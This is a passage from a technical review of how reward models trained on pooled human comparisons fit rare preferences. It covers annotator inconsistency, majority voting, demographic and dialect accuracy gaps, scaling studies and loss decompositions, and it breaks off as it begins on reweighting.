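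Ghafouri and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from PRISM, where some people happened to score the same response to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. One annotator scored an ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, then 50, then 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

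They classified 57% of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences and 9% as mistakes in using the scale. Only one case looked like a real but unsettled preference. The cases were selected for being inconsistent, so these shares don't apply to PRISM's ratings as a whole. The researchers inferred each type from the content. They counted all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to prefer one score to another.

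It is unclear how common such inconsistency is in PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues report that scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs of similar items rated by the same person, but in an appendix they give 55% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. They selected pairs by how similar the prompts were, and PRISM's participants often scored several models' answers to one prompt. The larger set may therefore include many different answers that deserved different scores.

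Inconsistent scores also matter less for reward models than they appear to. A person may score two responses 90 and 80 in a generous mood, and 60 and 50 on another day. Both scores differ by 30 points between the two days, but the person still prefers the same response, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only that preference. The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* are therefore a better guide to consistency here, though there are far fewer of them.

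Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One annotator gave a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems the maximum rating of 100, and gave a reworded version 0. But there were only three such pairs, and the researchers themselves decided that they were equivalent.

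They argue that inattention cannot explain all of this, because inconsistencies remained among annotators who passed attention checks. Background, politics and personality also explained very little of the variation. Less consistent annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing them changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. This finding has the greatest consequences for rare preferences, but it is harder to interpret.

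In this analysis, an annotator counted as inconsistent if their ratings within a theme, such as privacy, varied a lot compared with a random selection of their ratings. But requests about privacy can range from harmless to serious, so someone who rated the harmless ones 10 and the serious ones 90 would look less consistent than someone who rated them all 90. Filtering out inconsistent annotators could therefore remove people who hold a careful but more permissive view. Ghafouri and colleagues say that whether such filtering improves reward models remains an open question.

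### What majority voting removes

A majority vote discards rare views far more often than common ones. Suppose three random annotators label each pair and a developer keeps the response that at least two chose. An annotator's label survives only if at least one of the other two agrees. If 80% of the population shares that annotator's view, the label survives 96% of the time. If 30% share it, the label survives 51% of the time, and if 5% share it, only 10% of the time.

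Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined what majority voting removes from HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts, so a majority vote discards at least 16% of the training labels. Annotators also disagreed on 950 test posts, and for 43% of these they disagreed only over whether the post was hate speech or offensive. The discarded labels are therefore concentrated in posts where people may differ on what separates hate speech from offensive language.

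Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three text classifiers based on BERT, a small language model from 2018. One learned from majority labels, one learned from the proportion of annotators who chose each label, and one had a separate output for each of 106 annotators.

| Training | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% |
| Proportions of labels | 80.2% | 57.7% |
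| Separate output for each annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% |

On disputed posts, only about 30% of each classifier's predictions matched a label from the minority. The classifier with separate outputs averaged them before making a prediction, so the test does not show how well it predicted individual annotators.

The lower accuracy on disputed posts also comes partly from the labels, because a majority vote of three people is unreliable when opinion is closely divided. If 60% of the population considers a post offensive and 40% considers it hateful, a random panel of three will label it offensive only 65% of the time. A model that always predicted the population's majority view would be marked wrong the other 35% of the time.

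HateXplain offers some evidence about whether carelessness explains disagreement, because its annotators highlighted the words that led them to their label. If people disagreed because some had misread the post, those who chose different labels should have highlighted different words. Muhumuza and colleagues checked this for posts that annotators had called either hateful or offensive. For each pair of annotators, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. This overlap averaged 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference small enough to be chance. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels.

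Careless reading is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disputes. But the annotators may still not have had stable views. Someone who couldn't decide between "hateful" and "offensive" might highlight the relevant slur and then pick a label almost at random. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three labels per post are too few to distinguish a real difference in standards from noise.

### Telling a rare view from a careless label

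The most useful new data would come from a fixed panel of people who all compare the same AI responses. Each person would judge some pairs again days later, with the responses in reverse order, and could say they had no preference. Researchers could then estimate each person's support rate from the panel's labels and the ceiling on accuracy from the repeated judgments. None of the five datasets described above was designed to provide both.

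Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that having annotators repeat 5% of their work raises labelling costs by only 5%, and they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person. That many repeats is enough to study groups, but not to classify individuals with confidence. Someone who follows a rare view 90% of the time would make the same choice again on about 16 of 20 items, and someone with Farid's error rate on about 12. Chance can shift either number by two or more, but the averages for 50 people of each kind would be easy to tell apart.

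Researchers can also look for stable tastes without repeating any item, by checking whether people who dissent on one set of pairs tend to dissent on another. This avoids the risk that people remember their earlier answers, but it needs many labels from each person and several pairs that involve the same taste.

Neither method would detect a consistent misunderstanding. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting. Both will repeat their choices. A personalized model could learn to predict both sets of choices, but clearer instructions might remove the disagreement. Interviewing annotators would help identify such cases.

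With repeated labels, researchers could compare the model's accuracy for each person with that person's ceiling. Suppose a reward model is right 60% of the time for people with low support rates. If those people repeat 82% of their choices, their ceiling could be as high as 90%, and a better model might predict their choices much more accurately. If they repeat only 58%, the ceiling is at most 70%, and most of the accuracy gap between them and more consistent annotators would remain with any model.

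## Are the badly fitted preferences those of demographic and cultural minorities?

Few datasets let researchers measure how rare a person's preferences are, but several record age, religion, ethnicity or country, so researchers have looked for accuracy gaps between demographic groups. Most gaps found are below 10 percentage points, compared with 30 to 47 points between common and rare tastes in simulated populations. Demographic minorities may mostly want the same things from a chatbot as everyone else. But people with rare preferences may also be spread across every group, in which case group averages would hide the reward model's lower accuracy for them.

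### Reading opinions off a reward model

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with the answers that people in 60 overlapping groups gave to 493 questions in US opinion surveys. A reward model cannot fill in a survey, so Elle paired each question $q$ with each possible answer $c$, recorded the reward $r(q,c)$, and converted the rewards into probabilities:

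$$P(c \mid q)=\frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}.$$

When there are two possible answers, this is exactly the Bradley-Terry model's prediction. Elle then calculated how far these probabilities would have to shift along the answer scale to match a group's real answers, and rescaled the result so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the worst possible match.

The models best matched people from the American South and people with little formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked well, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked badly.

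The match depended more on the model than on the group. On PRISM, for which Elle used a different distance measure, the match with all participants together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. But the order of the groups tended to be similar from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the US surveys, where 1 would mean identical orders. The correlation was 0.91 among income groups but only 0.30 among ethnic groups.

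These scores partly depend on how strongly a model favours one answer. Suppose a group divides 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four ordered answers. A model that gives every answer the same reward would score 0.83 despite having learned nothing about the group, while one that put all its probability on the group's favourite answer would score 0.67. Divided groups may therefore appear better matched than groups with strong shared views, which could help explain the low ranking of people with extreme politics. The scores also measure agreement with survey answers, not accuracy in predicting which of two chatbot responses a person prefers.

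### Agreement with each group's choices

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, measured that accuracy directly. They paired chatbot responses that PRISM's participants had scored, and checked how often each of nine reward models ranked a pair as the participant had. For each demographic attribute, they reported the gap between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups. The table shows the range and average of these gaps across the nine models, and the number of people in the smallest group compared.

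| Attribute | Range of gaps (points) | Average gap (points) | People in smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 | 11.6 | 3 |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 | 7.7 | 5 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 | 5.9 | 43 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 | 5.8 | 8 |
| Education | 2.5–6.0 | 4.4 | 3 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 | 3.7 | 95 |
| Employment | 1.3–5.3 | 3.7 | 43 |
| Marital status | 2.0–7.3 | 3.6 | 21 |
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 | 2.5 | 20 |

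The largest gaps are between religious groups, but these include some of the smallest groups. PRISM includes three Sikhs, five Hindus and six followers of folk religions. The three Sikhs contributed 52 interactions, each a message and the responses they scored. If each interaction were one independent test and a model were right about 60% of the time, the standard error of its accuracy for this group would be about 7 percentage points.

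Chance alone can also produce a large gap between the highest and lowest of several noisy figures. If a model were equally accurate for all ten religious groups, the gap would still average about 11 points with group sizes like PRISM's, close to the 11.6 observed. This estimate is rough because some interactions provide more than one pair, which would reduce the chance gap, while judgments from the same few people are related, which would increase it. One of the models had a gap of 10.1 points between religious groups that was not statistically significant (p = 0.22).

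The evidence is better for location, where even the smallest group has 43 people. By the same calculation, chance alone would produce a gap of about 3.5 points, but the average observed gap was 5.9, and the differences were highly significant for eight of the nine models. Reward models therefore probably predict people in some parts of the world less accurately than people in others, by a few points. For gender, chance alone would produce about 2 of the 2.5 points observed.

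Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group, and compared the average rewards. Answers written as a non-religious person averaged −6.33, as a Christian −6.94, as a Muslim −7.08 and as a Buddhist −7.23. Answers written as a white person averaged −5.47, and as an Indigenous person −6.33. But GPT-4o wrote every answer, so the rewards may reflect its stereotypes of each group or the quality of its writing.

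They then tried to correct the reward models with a method called FaRM, which trains a model to give similar rewards to answers written from different groups' perspectives, with a penalty that keeps its parameters close to their original values. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the average gap between groups across the nine attributes fell from 5.5 points to 3.1. The model's scores on four standard tests of chat, safety and reasoning also fell, by 5 to 11 points.

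A smaller gap between groups does not necessarily mean that anyone is better served. Li and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the best solution would be to give every answer the same reward. Such a model would have no gap because it would be right 50% of the time for every group. They report that agreement improved for groups the original models had matched poorly, though it may have fallen slightly for some others. But a religious user may want a reward model to prefer answers from their own perspective, and a model that is indifferent between perspectives would not do that.

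### When the dialect is rare and the preference is not

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. It used software to rewrite the prompts and responses in 1,843 mainstream English preference pairs with the grammar and pronunciation-based spelling of AAL. Accuracy fell for every model, by 4 percentage points on average and by up to 7. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

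In one pair, a user asks for their partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model correctly preferred the refusal when the text was in mainstream English, but preferred the response "1234" when the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

Like the beekeeping question in Scots, this test involves rare text and a common preference. Mire and colleagues kept the original labels, assuming that rewriting a response does not change whether it is the better one. The test therefore does not measure what AAL speakers want. Mire and colleagues also cite a study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less desirable than one that used standard English.

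Some of the drop may also come from the rewriting. The software turned "lines of credit" into "lans of credit" and "types" into "tops", which may confuse a model for reasons unrelated to dialect. When Mire and colleagues compared single texts instead of preference pairs, all 17 models gave the machine-made AAL lower rewards than the originals. With pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models gave significantly higher rewards to the mainstream version and nine to the AAL version. The human-written texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, so they are also an unusual input for a reward model.

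### Why equal rewards do not mean equal accuracy

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, measured fairness by average reward. Their groups were eight academic disciplines, including physics, economics and computer science. They gave eight reward models the titles of 2,000 papers from each discipline, with the real abstracts as responses, and reasoned that a fair model should reward expert writing equally in every field.

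Song and colleagues divided the difference between the highest and lowest averages by the overall average. The result was 9.8% and 12.5% for the two models that ranked highest on a general benchmark, and 40% to 263% for the other six. They conclude that the best reward models are also fairer.

These percentages are hard to interpret because rewards have no natural zero. Suppose a model's average reward is 1 for economics and 3 for physics. The difference is 100% of the overall average, but adding 10 to every reward would reduce it to 17% without changing any rankings. A second measure in the same study compares the differences between disciplines with the variation within them, and it orders the models differently. The model with the 12.5% difference has the second-largest disparity of the eight on that measure.

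We could learn little about accuracy from even a sound comparison of average rewards, because accuracy depends on how a model ranks responses to the same prompt. A model could give the first response to every prompt a reward of 2 and the second a reward of 0. If one group always prefers the first response and another always prefers the second, the average reward is 1 for both groups, but the model is 100% accurate for the first group and 0% accurate for the second. Adding 5 to every reward on one group's prompts would raise that group's average by 5 without changing the model's accuracy.

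In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), a reward model gave identical responses a reward about 0.24 higher when the prompt had a white or male attribute. According to the paper, this constant advantage doesn't affect a training method that compares responses only within one prompt. The model also favoured responses tailored to the demographic details in the prompt, which does affect training because it changes which response gets the higher reward.

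Song and colleagues show differences in how models score kinds of text. They do not test whether economists or physicists prefer the responses that a model scores highly, so their result does not show how well models predict a minority's choices.

### How much a demographic label predicts

If rare preferences mostly belonged to demographic minorities, knowing people's demographics should make their choices easier to predict. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this with five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and safety. They trained a language model with the same kind of scoring layer as a reward model, and gave it either the text alone or the text plus information about the annotator. That information was the annotator's age, gender, race and education, an identifying number, or both.

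Demographic details slightly improved predictions of how people in the training data would rate new texts, and each person's identifying number improved them much more. Adding the details to the number made no substantial difference. None of this information helped noticeably for people the model had never seen. Orlikowski and colleagues traced the small improvement from demographic details mainly to annotators with a unique combination of traits. If only one annotator in a dataset is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, her details identify her, and the model can learn her rating habits without learning anything about other women like her.

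Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reached the opposite conclusion on hate speech and toxic comments. They argue that earlier studies used too few traits, and they added others, including political views and sexuality. They measured F1, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and has a maximum of 1. A model given demographic details scored 0.725 on hate speech, compared with 0.608 for a model with a separate output for each annotator. On toxic comments, the scores were 0.645 and 0.543.

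However, Zhang and Çöltekin divided their data by text, so most annotators appear in both the training and test data. Their hate speech data include seven traits per person. If each trait had only four possible values, there would be over 16,000 combinations for about 2,300 annotators, so many people's traits could again identify them individually. The comparison model was also weak, as they acknowledge, because it had to learn each person's output from about 20 labels or fewer. Their result is therefore compatible with that of Orlikowski and colleagues. Testing the longer list of traits on people absent from the training data would show whether religion or politics predicts something that age and education do not.

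Describing a group to a reward model does not seem to help either. Elle added details such as a person's age, income or religion to the survey questions, and most models then matched the group's opinions less well.

Groups can differ in their preferences even when knowing a person's group doesn't help predict what that person prefers. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another, equally large group prefer brief answers. Someone who guesses that everybody prefers brief answers is right 55% of the time, and knowing each person's group doesn't improve on that.

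### What a group average can hide

In the DSP simulation, accuracy differed by 47 points between people with common and rare tastes. If 5% of every religious group had the rare tastes, an audit by religion would show no difference in average accuracy. If the share were 10% in one group and 5% in another, the gap between them would be only 2.4 points. Differences as small as those in PRISM could therefore coexist with much larger differences between individuals. This is plausible because demographic details are only weakly linked to individual judgments, though the evidence for that comes mainly from ratings of offensive or impolite text.

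A small gap in overall accuracy between demographic groups can hide a large gap on particular topics. Members of a religious minority, for example, may have the same preferences as everyone else except on prompts about religion. If a reward model were 60 percentage points less accurate for them on those prompts, and those prompts made up 5% of the total, its overall accuracy for them would be only 3 points lower. An audit that measured accuracy separately for each topic would detect this if it included enough people from the minority.

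Auditing a reward model's accuracy by demographic or cultural group is useful even if most rare preferences aren't those of minorities. A model that is 5 percentage points less accurate for people in one region serves them worse, whatever the cause. Developers can often check for such gaps even when they can't measure anyone's support rate. But passing such an audit is only weak evidence that a model predicts rare preferences well.

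### Do smaller groups in the training data fare worse?

None of these studies compares reward model accuracy for a demographic group with that group's share of the annotators who supplied the training labels. Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps between locations reflect where companies hire annotators, but they note that real preference datasets do not show each annotator's demographic traits. PRISM's group sizes cannot stand in for those shares, because PRISM was the test data. The rewards for GPT-4o's answers also do not consistently rise with PRISM's group sizes. Christians are the second-largest religious group in PRISM, with 458 people, yet the Christian answers received lower rewards than the answers for agnostics, a group of 63.

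The closest evidence is about the share of text rather than the share of people. Mire and colleagues used a dialect classifier to estimate how closely the public training data for 13 of their 17 models resembled AAL. The average scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.39 for human-written AAL. Models with higher averages tended to lose less accuracy on the rewritten pairs, but the correlation is only 0.30, which could easily be chance with 13 models. The averages also cover too narrow a range to show what a large increase in AAL text would do.

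Only the simulation by Chakraborty and colleagues directly varied a group's share and measured the reward model's accuracy for that group. Its two groups were instructed to want opposite things, which no two religions or regions do.

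## Do bigger models or more data close the gap?

When a reward model makes too many mistakes, developers usually train a larger one or collect more comparisons. Both tend to raise average accuracy, but whether they help people with rare preferences depends on the kind of error and on who supplies the new labels.

### Three kinds of scale

Developers can add parameters, collect more comparisons from the same mix of people, or collect more labels from people with rare preferences. The table shows how each option should affect the aggregation error of a pooled model and the estimation error of a model fitted separately to a small group.

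| What the developer adds | Aggregation error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | No change, unless the model can infer from the prompt who is asking | May fall, if a larger model learns more from each label |
| Comparisons from the same people | No change | Falls slowly, because few of the new labels come from the small group |
| Labels from people with rare preferences | Moves to the majority once the minority supplies most labels | Falls fastest |

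Even extra labels from the minority do little to help a pooled model at first. In the 80/20 example, doubling the minority's labels would lower the fitted probability of the majority's choice from 0.74 to 0.63, so the model would still rank that choice higher. As with reweighting, adding enough labels to reverse the ranking would only shift the error to the majority.

For a separate model, the source of the labels mainly affects how many the developer has to collect. In the DSP simulation, literary users supply 500 of 10,000 pairs. Doubling that number would take 500 new pairs from literary users, or 10,000 from the whole population. But the developer first has to find the literary users, and recruiting by age or religion may not help, because rare tastes need not match demographic groups.

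### Average accuracy in 2022

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured how accuracy grew with scale at the AI company Anthropic. They trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and found that accuracy on comparisons of helpfulness roughly followed

$$\text{Accuracy}\approx 0.72+0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}}+0.015\log\frac{D}{8\times10^4},$$

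where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. They do not state the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, doubling the data adds about 1 percentage point and doubling the parameters about half a point. With base 10, the gains are less than half as large. In either case, doubling the data is worth as much as multiplying the parameters by 4.4.

The formula is now mainly of historical interest, and it describes only average accuracy. It could hardly have shown much about rare preferences, because at one stage roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of the data. If 5% of people share a preference, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 randomly chosen people has it.

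In another experiment, closer to this question, Bai and colleagues trained models on 42,000 comparisons, in mixes ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. Models trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. Larger models were more accurate on both kinds, and the mix affected them less. When the researchers instead multiplied the weight of the harmlessness comparisons by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest.

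In this experiment, the minority is a type of comparison rather than a group of people. As Siththaranjan and colleagues found with similar data, the prompts indicate which standard applies. But when two people ask for the same career advice, their prompts don't indicate which standard applies to each of them.

### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on far more data. They collected 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as the chosen one. They then measured the models' Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets from other sources.

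On adversarial tests, where the worse answer is well written but contains an error or misses the point, loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. On objective tests, such as mathematics and programming, the largest model improved consistently. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some of these tests and got worse on others, and the smallest did not improve on any.

The subjective tests showed no such trend. Their labels came from GPT-4, HelpSteer2's annotators, and users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Loss soon levelled off or rose, and the 72-billion-parameter model did about as well as the one with 7 billion.

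Wang and colleagues think style partly explains this. Early in training, their models relied heavily on length and formatting to predict which answer had more votes, but they relied on these features less with more data and parameters. A model that has stopped favouring long answers will agree less with a test whose annotators favour them. After they adjusted for length, lists, headings and bold text, the largest model generally did better than the 7-billion-parameter one. More training data still didn't help, and they leave the reason open. The adjustment also made little difference on HelpSteer2, so style is a poor explanation for the lack of progress there.

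Using loss as the measure may also matter. Suppose 74% of annotators prefer response A. A model that gives A a 74% chance has an average loss of 0.57, the lowest possible. A model that gives A a 95% chance ranks the pair the same way, so it is just as accurate, but its average loss is 0.82. If larger models predict too strong a preference on pairs that divide people, as Zhang and colleagues found for large reward models, their loss can rise without any change in their rankings.

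Accuracy on subjective tests did improve when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary preference data. With about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, and after adjusting for style, the 7-billion-parameter model predicted 63.3% of the Chatbot Arena choices and the 72-billion-parameter model 64.8%. Training on the forum votes beforehand added 1.6 and 1.9 points. With 800,000 comparisons from another dataset, that earlier training added only 0.6 and 0.8 points. General data may therefore be most useful when labels for the task are scarce. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone fitting a model to a small group, although HelpSteer2 has few labels because it is a small dataset, not because its annotators had rare tastes.

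The study provides little evidence about rare preferences because it relies on net votes, which aggregate opinions and so discard rare views just as majority voting does. Collecting more of these pairs mostly adds more majority preferences. If 30% of voters share a taste and 21 voters each choose between two answers, the answer the minority prefers wins less than 3% of the time.

The other reason is that subjective preferences aren't always rare. Chatbot Arena users' choices mostly reflect tastes common among them. If StackExchange voters like concise answers and Arena users like long ones, the model is failing to transfer from one majority's taste to another's.

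Wang and colleagues found that their models improved on one rare kind of pair, in which the shorter answer had won more votes. In most pairs the longer answer had won, and the models soon ranked about 82% of these correctly. On the rare pairs they began at only 57%, then improved gradually as training continued, without getting worse on the common ones. Long-tail theory predicts this pattern for unusual inputs. The two kinds of pair don't conflict, because a model can learn what makes a short answer better in one case and a long answer better in another.

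### More detail cannot reconcile people who disagree

Larger models can usually represent text in more detail. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) examine how this affects a model that must give each response a single score. A reward model computes its score from a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, so two responses with the same representation must get the same score.

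The analysis concerns excess loss, or how far a model's loss is above that of an ideal predictor that knows the pooled probability $\bar p$ for every pair. It splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathcal L(r)-\mathcal L^*=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[D(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[D(\tilde p\,\|\,\hat p)\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs with the same representation, and $\hat p$ is the reward model's prediction. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one probability approximates another and is zero when they are equal. The embedding loss comes from information that the representation discards, and the agreement cost comes from forcing the remaining preferences onto one scale.

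Suppose three equally large groups compare career advice written as a list, an essay or a poem:

- Group 1 prefers the list to the essay and the essay to the poem.
- Group 2 prefers the essay to the poem and the poem to the list.
- Group 3 prefers the poem to the list and the list to the essay.

Two-thirds of people prefer the list to the essay, two-thirds prefer the essay to the poem, and two-thirds prefer the poem to the list. No set of scores can match this Condorcet cycle. A single reward does best by giving all three responses the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair. The table shows the resulting loss, averaged over the three pairs.

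| What the representation distinguishes | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Poems from prose | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| All three formats | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The more detailed representation lets the model detect the disagreement but not resolve it. Loss moves from one column to the other, and the total stays the same.

Dong, Yu and Poupart generalise this with a lower bound for a representation with $d$ dimensions:

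$$\mathcal L(r)-\mathcal L^*\;\ge\;2e_d+\tfrac12\,\ell_\delta^2\,\bar P_d^\delta.$$

The term $e_d$ is the average squared difference between $\bar p$ and $\tilde p$, and it cannot rise as the representation becomes more detailed. $\bar P_d^\delta$ measures how often three responses form a visible cycle in which each beats the next by a margin of at least $\delta$, with less weight on lopsided contests. The factor $\ell_\delta$ is the reward difference corresponding to that margin. The paper proves that a lower bound on $\bar P_d^\delta$ cannot fall as detail increases. In the career-advice example, the cycle term gives a lower bound of about a third of the actual agreement cost.

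They also measured both parts on simulated data and on real preferences, including joke ratings and sushi rankings. As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

However, more detail can't make the best achievable total worse. A model that can distinguish a list from an essay can still give them the same score, so it can produce every set of scores the cruder model can. If the total rises in practice, the cause must be how the scores were fitted or estimated, or limits placed on them.

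Excess loss also doesn't capture the simplest way a minority can lose, which is by being outvoted. In the 80/20 example, a reward difference of 1.05 matches the pooled probability of 0.74, so on a single conflict pair both parts of the excess loss are zero. Yet the model predicts the minority's choice only 10% of the time. The theorem concerns how inconsistent the population's average preferences are, and those averages can be fully consistent even when the minority is outvoted on every pair.

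### Rare groups in image and text classification

Researchers have tested model size more directly on tasks where everyone agrees on the right answer. They usually report worst-group accuracy, which is a model's lowest accuracy on any group. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear against water, so a model that relies on the background will misclassify the few that appear on land.

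Early results suggested that larger models widen the gap. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained image classifiers with extra weight on the rare groups (*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, 2020). One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom were blond men. The smallest model had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while the largest models had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower.

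They argue that a large model can fit the training data by using a shortcut for most examples and memorising the exceptions, so it labels every rare training image correctly but fails on new ones. A small model can't memorise as much, so the extra weight on rare examples forces it to learn features that work for both groups. In simulations, increasing model size stopped doing harm when the groups were equally large.

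Larger models look better without the extra weight. Pham, Chan and colleagues found in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) that size never hurt the worst group under ordinary training. Among pretrained models, which had already learned from other data, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and on a test of reasoning about sentences, but not on the celebrity photographs. Models trained from scratch didn't improve with size. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues also found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) that larger pretrained models generally helped, but only when the researchers appropriately balanced classes such as blond and non-blond.

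Developers build reward models from pretrained language models, so the favourable results are probably the better guide to rare kinds of text. WorldPM's gradual improvement on pairs where the shorter answer won fits them well, since length is a misleading cue in those pairs, as the background is in the waterbird images. These studies can't show what happens to a pooled model when people disagree, because everyone agrees on the correct label, even for a waterbird on land.

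They do suggest a risk that a personalized model could use "most people prefer the list" as a shortcut and memorise the choices of the few users who like poems. It would then predict those users' training labels almost perfectly but still rank lists above poems for them on new prompts. A large gap between training and test accuracy only for these users would be a warning sign.

### Predicting that people will disagree

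A model could also help by recognising when people's preferences differ, so that a developer can ask more people or offer more than one answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability in language models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The models estimated what share of annotators would choose each label in five datasets, including HelpSteer2.

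Across 30 combinations of dataset and prompting method, larger models tended to be better at predicting the majority's label in 87% of cases, and at predicting which items would divide people in 73%. On the items that divided people most, they tended to be better at estimating the split in only 57%. On the HelpSteer2 pairs that divided people most, larger models tended to do worse in five of six combinations. Each of these trends is uncertain because it is based on only five model sizes.

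Performance was also poor in absolute terms. On a random sample of HelpSteer2 pairs, the best correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.23. On the most divided pairs, the best language model was off by 18 percentage points on average. Always predicting 50% would have been off by at most 17 points, because the minority made up between a third and a half of annotators on those pairs.

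ModernBERT, a small model trained on human labels, was off by only 9 points on these pairs. Ni and colleagues take this as evidence that human labels are valuable. But on the random sample, ModernBERT's predictions had almost no correlation with actual disagreement, so it may have predicted a fairly even split for every pair.

Reasoning had mixed effects. Prompting ordinary chat models to think step by step improved their estimates for the most divided items in 70% of comparisons. Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as DeepSeek-R1, gave better estimates for these items than comparable chat models in only 18% of comparisons. In a small set of examples the researchers read, the reasoning models' answers mostly treated everyone as applying the annotation guidelines the same way, while the chat models' answers took people's different backgrounds into account.

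Newer models may do better than these, which all date from early 2025 or before. Lowmanstone and colleagues' larger 2026 comparison can't settle this, because every algorithm in it had fewer than 2 billion parameters. Even a perfect forecast that 5% of people will choose the poem does not identify which people will choose it.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to plot a reward model's accuracy for people with rare preferences against the model's size. Bai and colleagues varied model size and the mix of data, but they looked at types of comparison rather than people with rare preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the share of people with a rare preference, but used only one model size.

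The DSP simulation would be a good place to start because we already know what an ideal pooled model would score. Researchers could train pooled and personalized models from one family at five or six sizes, from under 1 billion to over 30 billion parameters. They could train each size on three datasets: the original 10,000 pairs, ten times as many pairs from the same mix of users, and the original pairs plus extra pairs from users with rare tastes. They would need to repeat each run several times, since chance differences between runs could hide a small trend.

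Adding parameters or data from the same mix should lower the pooled models' minority accuracy towards the ideal model's 25%, unless the prompts reveal users' tastes. The personalized models are harder to predict. If larger ones are more accurate for the minority with the same 10,000 pairs, limited capacity is part of the problem. If only the extra pairs from users with rare tastes help, the main problem is too few labels from those users.

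Researchers could run a rough test with real people using the prompts in Community Alignment that have at least ten annotators, provided that enough of the same people answered many of them. They would need to hold out some of each person's choices and report accuracy separately for the pairs on which that person disagreed with most others. Otherwise, a larger model could look fairer to people with rare preferences than it is, because it predicts better on the many pairs where everyone agrees.

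## Does giving rare preferences more weight close the gap?

Developers can change the balance between common and rare preferences by making some labels count for more during training, whereas a larger model or dataset leaves it unchanged. This requires no new annotators, but the developer has to know which labels reflect rare preferences. If the model can't distinguish between people, any accuracy gained for the minority on disputed pairs is lost for the majority. If it can, a modest extra weight may help the minority with little loss of accuracy for the majority.

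### Reweighting, oversampling and worst-group training

Reweighting multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss on each pair by a weight $w_g$, which depends on the group $g$ of the person who labelled it:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{weighted}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{g(i)}\,\ln\sigma(r_{\text{chosen},i}-r_{\text{rejected},i}).$$

Ordinary pooled training sets every weight to 1. Importance weighting, a common form of reweighting, sets each group's weight to its share of the population the developer cares about divided by its share of the training data.

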